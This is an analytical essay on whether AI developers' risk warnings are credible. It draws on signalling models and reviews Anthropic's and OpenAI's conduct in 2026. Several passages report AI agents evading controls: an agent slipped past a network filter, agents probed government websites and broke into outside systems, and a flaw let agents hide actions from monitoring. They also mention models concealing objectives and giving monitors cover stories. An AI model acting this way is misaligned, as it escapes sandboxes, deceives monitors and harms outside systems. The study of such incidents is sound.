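Business customers have reasons to buy that private users lack. A bank that hears a model can find flaws in most software may want it to find flaws in its own systems before criminals do. For such a customer, the warning nearly describes the product it wants, so the first two steps of the argument hold almost automatically. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, Altman called the decision "fear-based marketing", as Walker recounts. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool, also with restricted access. Restricting access turns away some paying customers at first, though it may also make the others keener to buy. Warnings that a model leaks data or ignores instructions should make a bank less willing to buy, because it would bear the losses itself.

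No experiment on AI warnings has used corporate buyers as participants. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by asking purchasing managers to choose between descriptions of imaginary suppliers, as Prissé and colleagues did with members of the public. The descriptions would randomly include a warning about dangerous capabilities, a warning about faults, or neither.

Investors are the audience for whom the danger-sells argument is most plausible, at least when the danger is extinction. Suppose there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that would make all investments worthless. Otherwise, a dollar in the developer's shares will grow to *V* and a dollar in some other company's shares to *W*. An investor compares

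(1 − p) × V with (1 − p) × W.

An investor would lose everything in the catastrophe with either company, so the factor (1 − p) is the same on both sides. The warning therefore gives even investors who believe it no financial reason to prefer the other company. If it also makes them think that the technology is more powerful, it raises *V* and makes the developer's shares more attractive.

Smaller dangers do not cancel out in this way, because a lawsuit, a costly break-in or a law that delays new models would reduce *V* and leave *W* unchanged. Investors should therefore care more about a report that a developer's agent entered a government website than about a speech on the end of humanity, even though the speech describes something far worse. A developer that issued warnings only to impress investors would stick to vast and distant dangers, but a sincere developer might do the same if it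 feared those dangers most.

### Anthropic's share sale as evidence

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 is the obvious place to look for investors' reactions. The company's registration document contained its long list of risks, and CNA's headline, *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* (2026), named both of the document's main themes. A week before the sale, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Four days later the figure was close to seven, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (2026).

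Order figures for share offerings exaggerate demand. Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, explains that banks choose the size of the offering, help set the price, collect the orders and then leak the total. Large investors expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for, so they ask for more than they want, and their orders are not binding. Kedrosky once bid for all of Facebook's offering. In 2026, small investors ordered 5,526 times the available shares of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, and within a week the price had fallen 46% from its opening high.

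A purchase is better evidence than an order because the buyer has to pay. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times. The warnings have not deterred investors who buy at close to that price, but their purchases do not show that the warnings attracted them.

To measure the effect of the warnings, we would need to know what investors would have paid for the same company without them:

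effect of the warnings = price with warnings − price without warnings.

The order book can't show whether Anthropic's warnings raised or lowered its share price, because it records only what investors offered for a company that had issued them. Suppose investors pay $80 a share. If they would have paid $70 had Anthropic never mentioned catastrophe, the warnings added $10. If they would have paid $90, the warnings cost the company $10 a share, even though demand still looked strong.

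Investors also had other reasons to buy. Anthropic's revenue run rate, its current sales projected over a full year, had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to The Straits Times, and the chip maker Nvidia planned to buy about $10 billion of shares. Comparing Anthropic with SpaceX, whose offering drew orders more slowly, does not show whether the warnings raised demand, because a rocket company and an AI developer differ in many ways besides their public statements about extinction.

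Once a company's shares trade every day, researchers could try an event study, which compares the change in a share's price when news arrives with the change they would expect from the rest of the market:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

To measure how warnings affect a developer's share price, researchers would need warnings that did not coincide with a new model, a set of accounts or an incident report, and developers often publish these close together. If the share price typically moves 4% a day for unrelated reasons and a warning changes it by 1%, researchers would also need about (2.8 × 4 / 1)² ≈ 125 separate warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the valuation Anthropic was seeking, a 1% change is worth about $14 billion, so a single speech could gain or lose its shareholders that much without a statistician being able to distinguish the change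 from an ordinary day's trading.

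## What makes a warning credible: cost, verifiability and the speaker's interest

Even an exact measure of how a warning moved a developer's share price would show only how investors judged the warning, and they may have been wrong to believe or doubt it. Economists study when to believe a speaker who knows more than the listener and has interests of their own. Three of their models fit AI developers' warnings. In the first, the speaker can say anything at no cost. In the second, the speaker can back up the words with a costly act. In the third, the speaker can reveal facts that others can check.

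### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who can send any message for free to a receiver, whose response affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The more similar their interests are, the more informative the messages can be. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the result stands.

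Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, and the public knows only that every value is equally likely. The public wants its caution to match the danger, but the developer always wants 10 points more, perhaps because strict rules would hold back its rivals. If the public believed exact reports, a developer that had measured 40 would report 50. The public would expect this and subtract 10, so the developer would add more, and soon the public could learn nothing from an exact number.

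A developer that wants more caution than the public does can still credibly give a rough warning. Suppose danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the developer wants 10 points more caution than the public, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level. The most informative arrangement then has two messages, "low" for dangers below 30 and "high" for dangers above. The public responds with the midpoint of each range, 15 or 65. A developer that has measured exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it is indifferent between the messages. Below 30 it does better with "low", and above 30 with "high". If the developer wanted only 2 points of extra caution, five ranges would be possible. If it wanted 25 or more, the public could learn nothing from its messages.

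A statement that AI could cause human extinction is cheap talk, because the speaker gives up little by making it and nobody can check it at the time. The statement may be vague even if the speaker is hiding nothing, since a wary audience might not believe anything more precise. Precision alone does not make a figure such as a 25% chance of catastrophe more believable than "a serious risk".

### Costly signals

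Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can recognise good workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not bother with education if

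1 > 2 − y*,

and the more productive workers will get it if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, a less productive worker would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, which is less than the basic wage of 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, which is more than the basic wage. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education, even though it makes nobody more productive in this example.

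The signal works because it is harder for less productive workers to send. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. Similarly, a large expense by an AI developer proves little unless it would be harder to bear for a developer that isn't worried.

Imagine that delaying a model would cost a developer $2 billion in sales. A worried developer expects the delay to prevent harm that it values at $1.5 billion, so its net cost is $0.5 billion, while an unworried developer's net cost is the full $2 billion. The delay separates them only when

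net cost if worried < value of being believed < net cost if unworried.

If being believed is worth $1 billion to either company, only the worried one will delay. But governments and large customers may reward a reputation for caution enough to make it worth $3 billion. Both companies will then delay, and the public can no longer tell which is worried, so praise for costly gestures can make them less informative.

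Spence also pointed out that a signal may separate people by one ability and not by another. A delay might distinguish developers whose models are unfinished from those whose models are ready, without showing how worried either group is. Spence was describing job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate reporting. AI developers make public statements every few weeks, so a record of accuracy could partly substitute for a costly signal if somebody can check the statements afterwards.

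### Verifiable disclosure

Others may be able to check a developer's test results, unlike its forecasts, by repeating the tests. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it, either because customers can see a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible and assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything relevant.

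Suppose five developers run the same safety test and their models pass 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of it. Publishing is free. If nobody publishes, readers will assume that each model scored the average, 50%. The developers with 90% and 70% therefore gain by publishing, and readers then assume that the other three scored 30%, the average of that group. The developer with 50% now gains by publishing too, which lowers the average of the last two to 20%, so the developer with 30% publishes next. Readers can then infer that the only developer that hasn't published has the worst score.

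This reasoning depends on readers knowing that a result exists. Milgrom acknowledged that the model treats even the claim "I have reported everything I know" as something the buyer can check. Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran, so they cannot tell whether it concealed a result or never ran the test.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. In that case the salesman can report his most favourable results, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer publishes three scores out of twenty and the lowest is 80%, a sensible reader will assume the other seventeen are 80% or below.

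Readers can interpret a speaker's silence about a result only if they know which result the speaker would have liked to publish. A salesman always wants the product to look good, but a developer that benefits from a reputation for building powerful models may want to publish evidence of dangerous abilities. If that developer doesn't mention hacking tests, it could mean that the model was poor at hacking.

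Most warnings combine these kinds of message. Kartik (2003) observed in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that people usually communicate through several channels at once, and can misrepresent things without penalty in only some of them. A single essay can contain a forecast, a test result and a promise, which deserve different amounts of belief.

| Part of a warning | Closest model | What a listener can infer |
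|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe | Cheap talk | A rough level of concern at best |
| Promise to act later | Cheap talk until the developer acts | Little, unless breaking the promise would be expensive |
| Delayed launch | Costly signal | Worry, if an unworried developer would not have delayed |
| Test result that outsiders can repeat | Verifiable disclosure | The result itself, and perhaps that unpublished ones are less welcome to the developer |
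| Incident report | Verifiable disclosure where victims or records can confirm it | What happened, but not how many incidents the developer left out |
| Risk factors in a prospectus | Partly verifiable disclosure, since investors can sue | Which risks the lawyers thought material, but little about how likely they are |

### From the warning to the speaker's belief

How far a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much more often a worried developer would issue it than an unworried one. The odds formula applied earlier to bad faith, known as Bayes' rule, gives the exact amount:

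posterior odds that the developer is worried = prior odds × (chance of the warning if worried / chance of the warning if unworried).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is worried about AI, which is odds of 1 to 1. The developer then says that AI could be catastrophic. The listener thinks that 90% of worried developers would say so, and that 60% of unworried ones would too, to get attention or to sound responsible. The odds that the developer is worried rise to 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, a probability of 60%.

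Now suppose the developer shelves a finished model. The listener thinks that 50% of worried developers would do this but only 5% of unworried ones. The odds that the developer is worried become 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, a probability of about 91%. A worried developer is less likely to shelve a model than to make a speech, but shelving is far better evidence of worry because so few unworried developers would do it.

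On the same numbers, a developer's inaction or silence is also evidence about whether it is worried. If the developer doesn't shelve the model, the probability that it is worried falls from 50% to about 34%. If it never makes even the easy statement, the probability falls from 50% to 20%. Silence is therefore much more informative than the statement, which raised the probability by only 10 points.

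Repeating such a statement adds little evidence, because an unworried developer that had a reason to make it once probably has the same reason to make it again. The likelihood ratio for each repetition is therefore close to 1. A listener who treated five such statements as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability to 88%.

Nobody has measured these percentages for real developers, but the formula still helps a critic and a defender find which number they disagree about. That number will usually be how often an unworried developer would have issued the same warning.

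### From belief to fact

Even the 91% is only the probability that the developer is worried. A listener who wants to know whether the danger is real needs a second calculation. If the act is informative about the danger only because it reveals the developer's belief, then

chance of danger = chance worried × chance of danger if worried + chance unworried × chance of danger if unworried.

Suppose developers are poor judges, so that the danger is real 30% of the time when they are worried and 20% of the time when they aren't. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is worried should put the chance of danger at 25%. If the developer then shelves its model and the listener becomes 91% sure that it is worried, the estimate rises only to about 29% (0.91 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.20). If developers were good judges, with figures of 60% and 10%, the same act would raise the estimate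 from 35% to about 55%.

Self-selection is one reason a sincere developer may judge badly. Milgrom analyses a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. Companies bidding for an oil field each estimate how much oil it holds. Even if their estimates are right on average, the winner has probably guessed too high. Similarly, suppose 100 people estimate how powerful AI will become, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the person with the highest estimate starts an AI company. That founder's estimate will be about 25 points too high on average, even without any lying or wishful thinking.

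The comparison is loose, since founders also need money and skill. Selection also has a less clear effect on beliefs about AI's danger than on beliefs about its power. People who think AI will be very powerful have reason to think it dangerous, but those who fear it most may refuse to build it. Selection could therefore produce leaders who overestimate the technology's power and underestimate the risk from their own company's work on it. Their staff's agreement is weak support for their views, because many employees joined for the same reasons.

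Bidders can protect themselves by lowering their bids and gathering more information. Similarly, a listener can discount the developer's estimate and ask people who know the technology well but chose not to join the industry.

Motivated belief is another possible source of error, since people sometimes believe what is useful or flattering to them. Believing that AI will transform the world makes an executive's job seem more important, and believing that only a careful company can build it safely gives the executive a reason to keep building. Either belief might be correct. Cain's coin and house experiments found little sign that advisers came to believe their own inflated advice, but those advisers worked on the task for minutes rather than the years executives spend on theirs.

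Costly signals offer no protection against self-deception, because someone who has talked themselves into a belief will make sacrifices to act on it as readily as someone who reached it from good evidence.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners consider why a speaker might take a position, usually without calculating odds. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, described in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. When he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, he persuaded hardly anyone. As with Kelley's car seller, self-interest explained the second argument but not the first.

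Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Participants read about a town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers described the dispute so that participants began with neutral opinions. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the environment.

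Some participants learned that the candidate had past ties either to industry or to environmental groups. Those who learned of environmental ties thought him sincere but did not think his position more likely to be right, because they expected his background to have given him a one-sided view. The researchers call this expected distortion a knowledge bias. The candidate was less persuasive with environmental ties than with industry ties.

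Other participants learned that the audience was either company workers or environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism. When the candidate told the second group what it wanted to hear, participants thought him insincere and again found him less persuasive. The researchers call this a reporting bias, because listeners suspect that the speaker is not reporting what he believes.

The distinction matches the two steps a listener takes, from the warning to the speaker's belief and from that belief to the fact. An executive who has worried about AI for twenty years may seem sincere but fail to convince listeners, as the environmentalist did. One who tells a committee of worried legislators that AI is dangerous risks seeming insincere. By the same reasoning, a warning should persuade most when it comes from someone who used to dismiss the danger, or when the audience doesn't want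 to hear it.

Defying listeners' expectations does not reliably make a speaker more persuasive. Wood lists several studies in which such speakers seemed more honest and were more persuasive, but notes that other studies did not find the effect and that few measured what listeners had expected. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, speakers who took the expected side lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers about whom listeners had no expectations. Wood also predicted that surprise would not help a speaker whose position was very far from the listener's own, since listeners might refuse to accept that the facts had led anyone to that position. People who consider extinction from AI science fiction could reject a warning about it for this reason.

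### When listeners misjudge the speaker's interest

Listeners credit a speaker for overcoming the interest they think the speaker has, which may not be the real one. Macmillan's psychology textbook says that communicators gain trust by taking a position that "seems to be opposed" to their self-interest. It also describes companies that pay people to pose as delighted customers online, with deliberate typing errors, so that readers will think the reviewers have nothing to sell.

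Suppose listeners assume that a warning drives customers away, so they expect 50% of worried developers to issue it but only 10% of unworried ones. If they initially put the chance that a developer is worried at 50%, hearing the warning should raise their estimate to 83%. But if the warning also attracts investors, 45% of unworried developers might issue it, and the correct estimate is 53%. The listeners' assumption about how the warning affects the company's finances has then misled them, even if the warning is entirely true.

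Listeners can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If warnings cost developers money but listeners treat them as marketing, listeners will settle on 53% when they should be at 83%.

The effect of an AI developer's risk warnings on demand for its products is still unknown. Whether the developer gains or loses overall also depends on whether the warnings help it recruit safety researchers or bring closer a law that hurts its smaller rivals. People who say that no company would call its own product dangerous unless it were true are assuming that the developer loses overall, while people who call the warnings a sales pitch are assuming that it gains. Without knowing the effect on demand, it is hard to tell which assumption is mistaken.

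### Six tests and how a developer could fake them

Listeners can look for conduct that would be much more common among worried developers than among unworried ones, which is more informative than guessing at the overall balance. Six tests follow from the models and experiments above.

1. Cost to the speaker. The question is what the developer gives up by warning, and whether an unworried company would have given it up too. A developer could fake this by presenting an unavoidable loss as a sacrifice, for example by delaying a model that wasn't ready or refusing customers it lacked the computing power to serve. Launch plans and contracts from before the announcement would help outsiders spot this.

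2. Outside verification. People whom the developer neither chose nor paid should be able to check its claims. A developer could invite evaluators but pick friendly ones, restrict what they see or reserve the right to approve their report. It could also publish a large volume of genuine results in which readers are unlikely to notice the missing ones. The terms of access matter more than the fact of it, especially whether evaluators can publish results that the developer dislikes.

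3. Specificity. A warning should name the system, the harm, and a probability or date, so that it can turn out to be wrong. In cheap talk a precise number is no more believable than a vague one, but it does allow people to build up a record of the speaker's accuracy. A developer could make precise claims about the distant future, when nobody will hold it to them, or make many forecasts and later quote only the successful ones.

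4. Consistency between audiences. A developer that tells legislators a disaster is likely should not tell investors that it is remote. Some drift is innocent. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974), in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, asked students to summarise a speech about legalising marijuana for a partner who seemed to support or oppose it. Judges who read summaries written for supporters thought that the original speech had been more favourable, and this tilt became clearer when students waited longer before writing. A difference in emphasis therefore proves little, while two incompatible estimates of the same risk prove much more. This test is the easiest to fake, because a press office can send the same script everywhere and save the other version for private meetings.

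5. Action when it is expensive. A developer may say in advance that it will stop training if a model reaches a certain level of danger. The test comes when a model reaches that level and a competitor is about to launch. A developer could fake resolve by setting the limit so high that it will never apply, by rewriting it as the model approaches, or by stopping with great publicity when little is at stake. Dated copies of the original promise make quiet revisions easier to find.

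6. Whom the proposed rules would bind. A worried developer should accept rules that restrict its own most advanced work. A rule that applies equally to everyone on paper may still favour the company that proposes it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. A developer could also support a strict bill that has no chance of passing while its lobbyists weaken the one that does. Lobbying records and written comments on draft laws are therefore more useful than speeches.

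A developer that isn't worried can easily pass the consistency test, so passing is weak evidence of worry, though failing can be strong evidence against it. When the test is whether a developer takes expensive action, passing is more conclusive than failing, because many worried developers will not act for fear that a less careful rival would take their place.

The tests also overlap. A developer that cancels a profitable launch passes both the first and the fifth with one decision, so a listener who adjusted the odds separately for each test would count the same evidence twice. A developer that passes the tests may still have a commercial motive, because a warning can be both sincere and strategic.

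Outside verification is the only one of the six that can settle whether the danger is real without a judgement about the developer. People can act on a confirmed danger whatever the developer's motive, as in the earlier hospital cases. Forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet cannot be verified this way, so the public has to rely more on the developer's conduct and on what other experts think.

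## How the developers' warnings compare with their conduct

Since 2019, AI developers have several times held back a model, stopped training one or withdrawn a promise to stop. The six tests for telling a worried developer from an unworried one work better on these decisions than on speeches, because most of the decisions left the company better or worse off.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

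In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text plausibly, but withheld the full version. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or write spam. OpenAI released the smallest version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

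OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 listed a few specific harms, and the staged release let outsiders check parts of it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size that anyone could already download. Two computer scientists from Brown University had also published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. By then, withholding the full model did very little to protect the public.

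OpenAI also gave up little by delaying the release, because it was a non-profit with no product to sell. A laboratory that wanted attention could have done the same without being worried about the model. A month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity may have helped, but the order of events does not show that OpenAI planned this. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, which is consistent with practising for more dangerous models. The lack of visible misuse doesn't refute the warning, since OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was possible.

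As OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark defended the GPT-2 decision. He later co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its June 2026 paper on self-improvement. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, holds this continuity against the company, but it could equally reflect a long-held belief or a practised technique.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps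 without similar safeguards. A week after the extension, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Outsiders confirmed part of the warning. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. A hospital therefore had reason to install known fixes quickly, but less reason to expect a large number of newly discovered flaws.

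Anthropic's conduct has a sincere explanation and a strategic one, and both could be correct. The sincere explanation is that Anthropic restricted access to give defenders a two-month start and used the time to build safeguards. A seven-month lead also roughly fits its estimate of when rivals would catch up. The strategic explanation is that the restricted preview advertised the model to the organisations most likely to pay for it, and general release followed eight days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale.

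It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up by restricting access, because it may not have been able to serve everyone. It charged $125 per million tokens of output for the preview (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $40 for the most expensive public models in November. Mills reports that the company admitted in its share prospectus that it had previously underestimated its need for computing power. If it was short of computing power in April, it gave up less by turning customers away. Capacity plans from before the announcement would show whether it could have served them.

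According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group also got around the restriction on the day of the announcement, reaching Mythos through a contractor's access. The breach is evidence of poor security, which a company can have even if it is worried about the risks, but it reduced the restriction's benefit to the public.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, distinguishes this from a pause that a company governs itself. A governed pause applies to building the next model, starts before release or at a threshold set before release, and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. Anthropic did not choose the suspension, so any loss it suffered is not evidence that the company was worried.

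### A promise withdrawn and training paused

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against, as *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. By June, Anthropic was offering to pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same.

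By dropping the promise, Anthropic did poorly on the test of whether a developer acts on its warnings when doing so is expensive. The company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion nine months after dropping it. As the promise became more likely to apply, it also became much more expensive to keep.

Still, a worried developer might prefer the conditional offer. Suppose it values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion, and a pause would cost it $20 billion. Pausing alone might lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion to it, so it keeps going. If everyone pauses, the chance might fall by 2 points, which is worth $200 billion, so it joins. An unworried developer can safely make the same offer if it expects the others to refuse. The offer is therefore weak evidence of worry, and the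 original promise would have been stronger evidence if Anthropic had kept it.

Anthropic did hold back voluntarily in some ways after February. In an August risk report, it described a stronger model, called Model 2, and wrote that "we do not currently have plans to release this model externally", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident about this model's risks than about those of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. In November, it disclosed that it had delayed a training run to improve security.

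A developer that keeps a model inside the company gives up sales, but it may still make progress toward more capable AI. An analyst who uses the name ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic could reach human-level general AI first if its rivals slowed down and it did not pause internally. A developer that expects AI to build better AI may therefore lose little of what it values most by withholding a model from customers, and delaying training would be a more direct sacrifice.

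OpenAI's rule was still in force when it was needed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger, regardless of plans for release. For hacking, OpenAI defines that level as the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this ability in Astra, a forthcoming model, and slowed work on it as the framework required.

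Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had stopped. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it had stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these uses one by one. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" but gave no total. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported the slowdown and a shift of resources towards safety.

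The September pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent with a search task got past a weak network filter and contacted a public chatbot outside its test environment. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within three more. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for business developers continued as normal.

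OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It resumed on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

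These pauses pass more of the tests than anything else in either company's record. They concerned models still in training, and the August slowdown followed a published rule while Anthropic and others were competing hard. OpenAI gave up a training run. But the September pause was short, paying customers lost nothing, and the announcement came within hours of the company disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on US government websites.

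The pauses are fairly good evidence that OpenAI was worried about losing control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but much weaker evidence about how likely it considers the kind of catastrophe it warned about at the United Nations. Even a company that thinks extinction is fantasy would have good reason to stop training agents that break into other people's computers, because it could face lawsuits, new laws and angry governments.

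In a pilot review of the safeguards earlier in 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Such a review is better evidence than an announcement, because a company could hardly have wanted the finding about unmonitored actions.

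### Why the prospectus contains warnings

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, a rocket company and AI rival (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Companies have a legal motive for including these warnings, since investors who lose money can sue over omitted risks but can't easily complain about risks they were told of. Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forecasts that come with meaningful cautions. It excludes initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle to them, known as the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out before the filing that these rules all assume the worst outcome is financial.

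A lawyer would therefore advise including a warning about catastrophe whatever the executives believed. If 95% of worried developers and 90% of unworried ones would include it, a listener who began at 50% should become only 51% sure that the developer is worried. If Anthropic had left it out after years of public warnings, the listener's estimate would have fallen to 33% on the same figures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the SEC does not vouch for the content.

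Anthropic warned investors about specific risks as well as a general danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also wrote that its models were getting better at evading safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which is useful to investors because it means shareholders would bear the loss.

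The filing also contains facts that others can confirm. Mills reports that four Anthropic models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. According to 北京商报, Anthropic had already disclosed three such incidents in the summer after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. An admission that a company could easily have avoided is better evidence of candour than one its lawyers insist on. By October, Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to insist on disclosure, because investors have sued companies for describing something that had already happened as only a possibility.

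Warnings written for investors describe harm to the public mainly as harm to the business. Anthropic says, for example, that models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

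### What Anthropic tells different audiences

Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warning to investors that AI "could" pose existential risks is consistent with that estimate, but it would also be consistent with an estimate of one in a million. A reader of the prospectus who did not know Amodei's estimate might therefore infer a far smaller danger than he believes in.

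In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the danger of AI seriously, reads the filing closely and concludes that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" for investors, along with its own willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and presents problems with its models' behaviour mostly as ordinary engineering matters. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the "danger sells" argument, because executives who thought that talk of extinction raised the share price would have had good reason to put more of it in a document meant to sell shares. However, lawyers may have insisted on dull wording.

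A more serious inconsistency concerns self-improvement. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down partly because AI plays a growing role in building its successors. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents getting AI to improve AI, or "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, but otherwise it would slow down only if the whole industry did too.

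These positions are compatible. A country can want a treaty that limits missiles and keep building them until its neighbours sign. But Anthropic tells the public that self-improvement is dangerous while telling investors that it intends to achieve it. Its statements to investors are the more reliable guide to what it will do if no agreement is reached, because investors can sue if they are misled.

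Outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to cancel a pause, so it lacks one common excuse for not pausing. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and doubts that the trust will act as a safety body.

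On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most capable models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the report. According to the sources, some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources also described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story.

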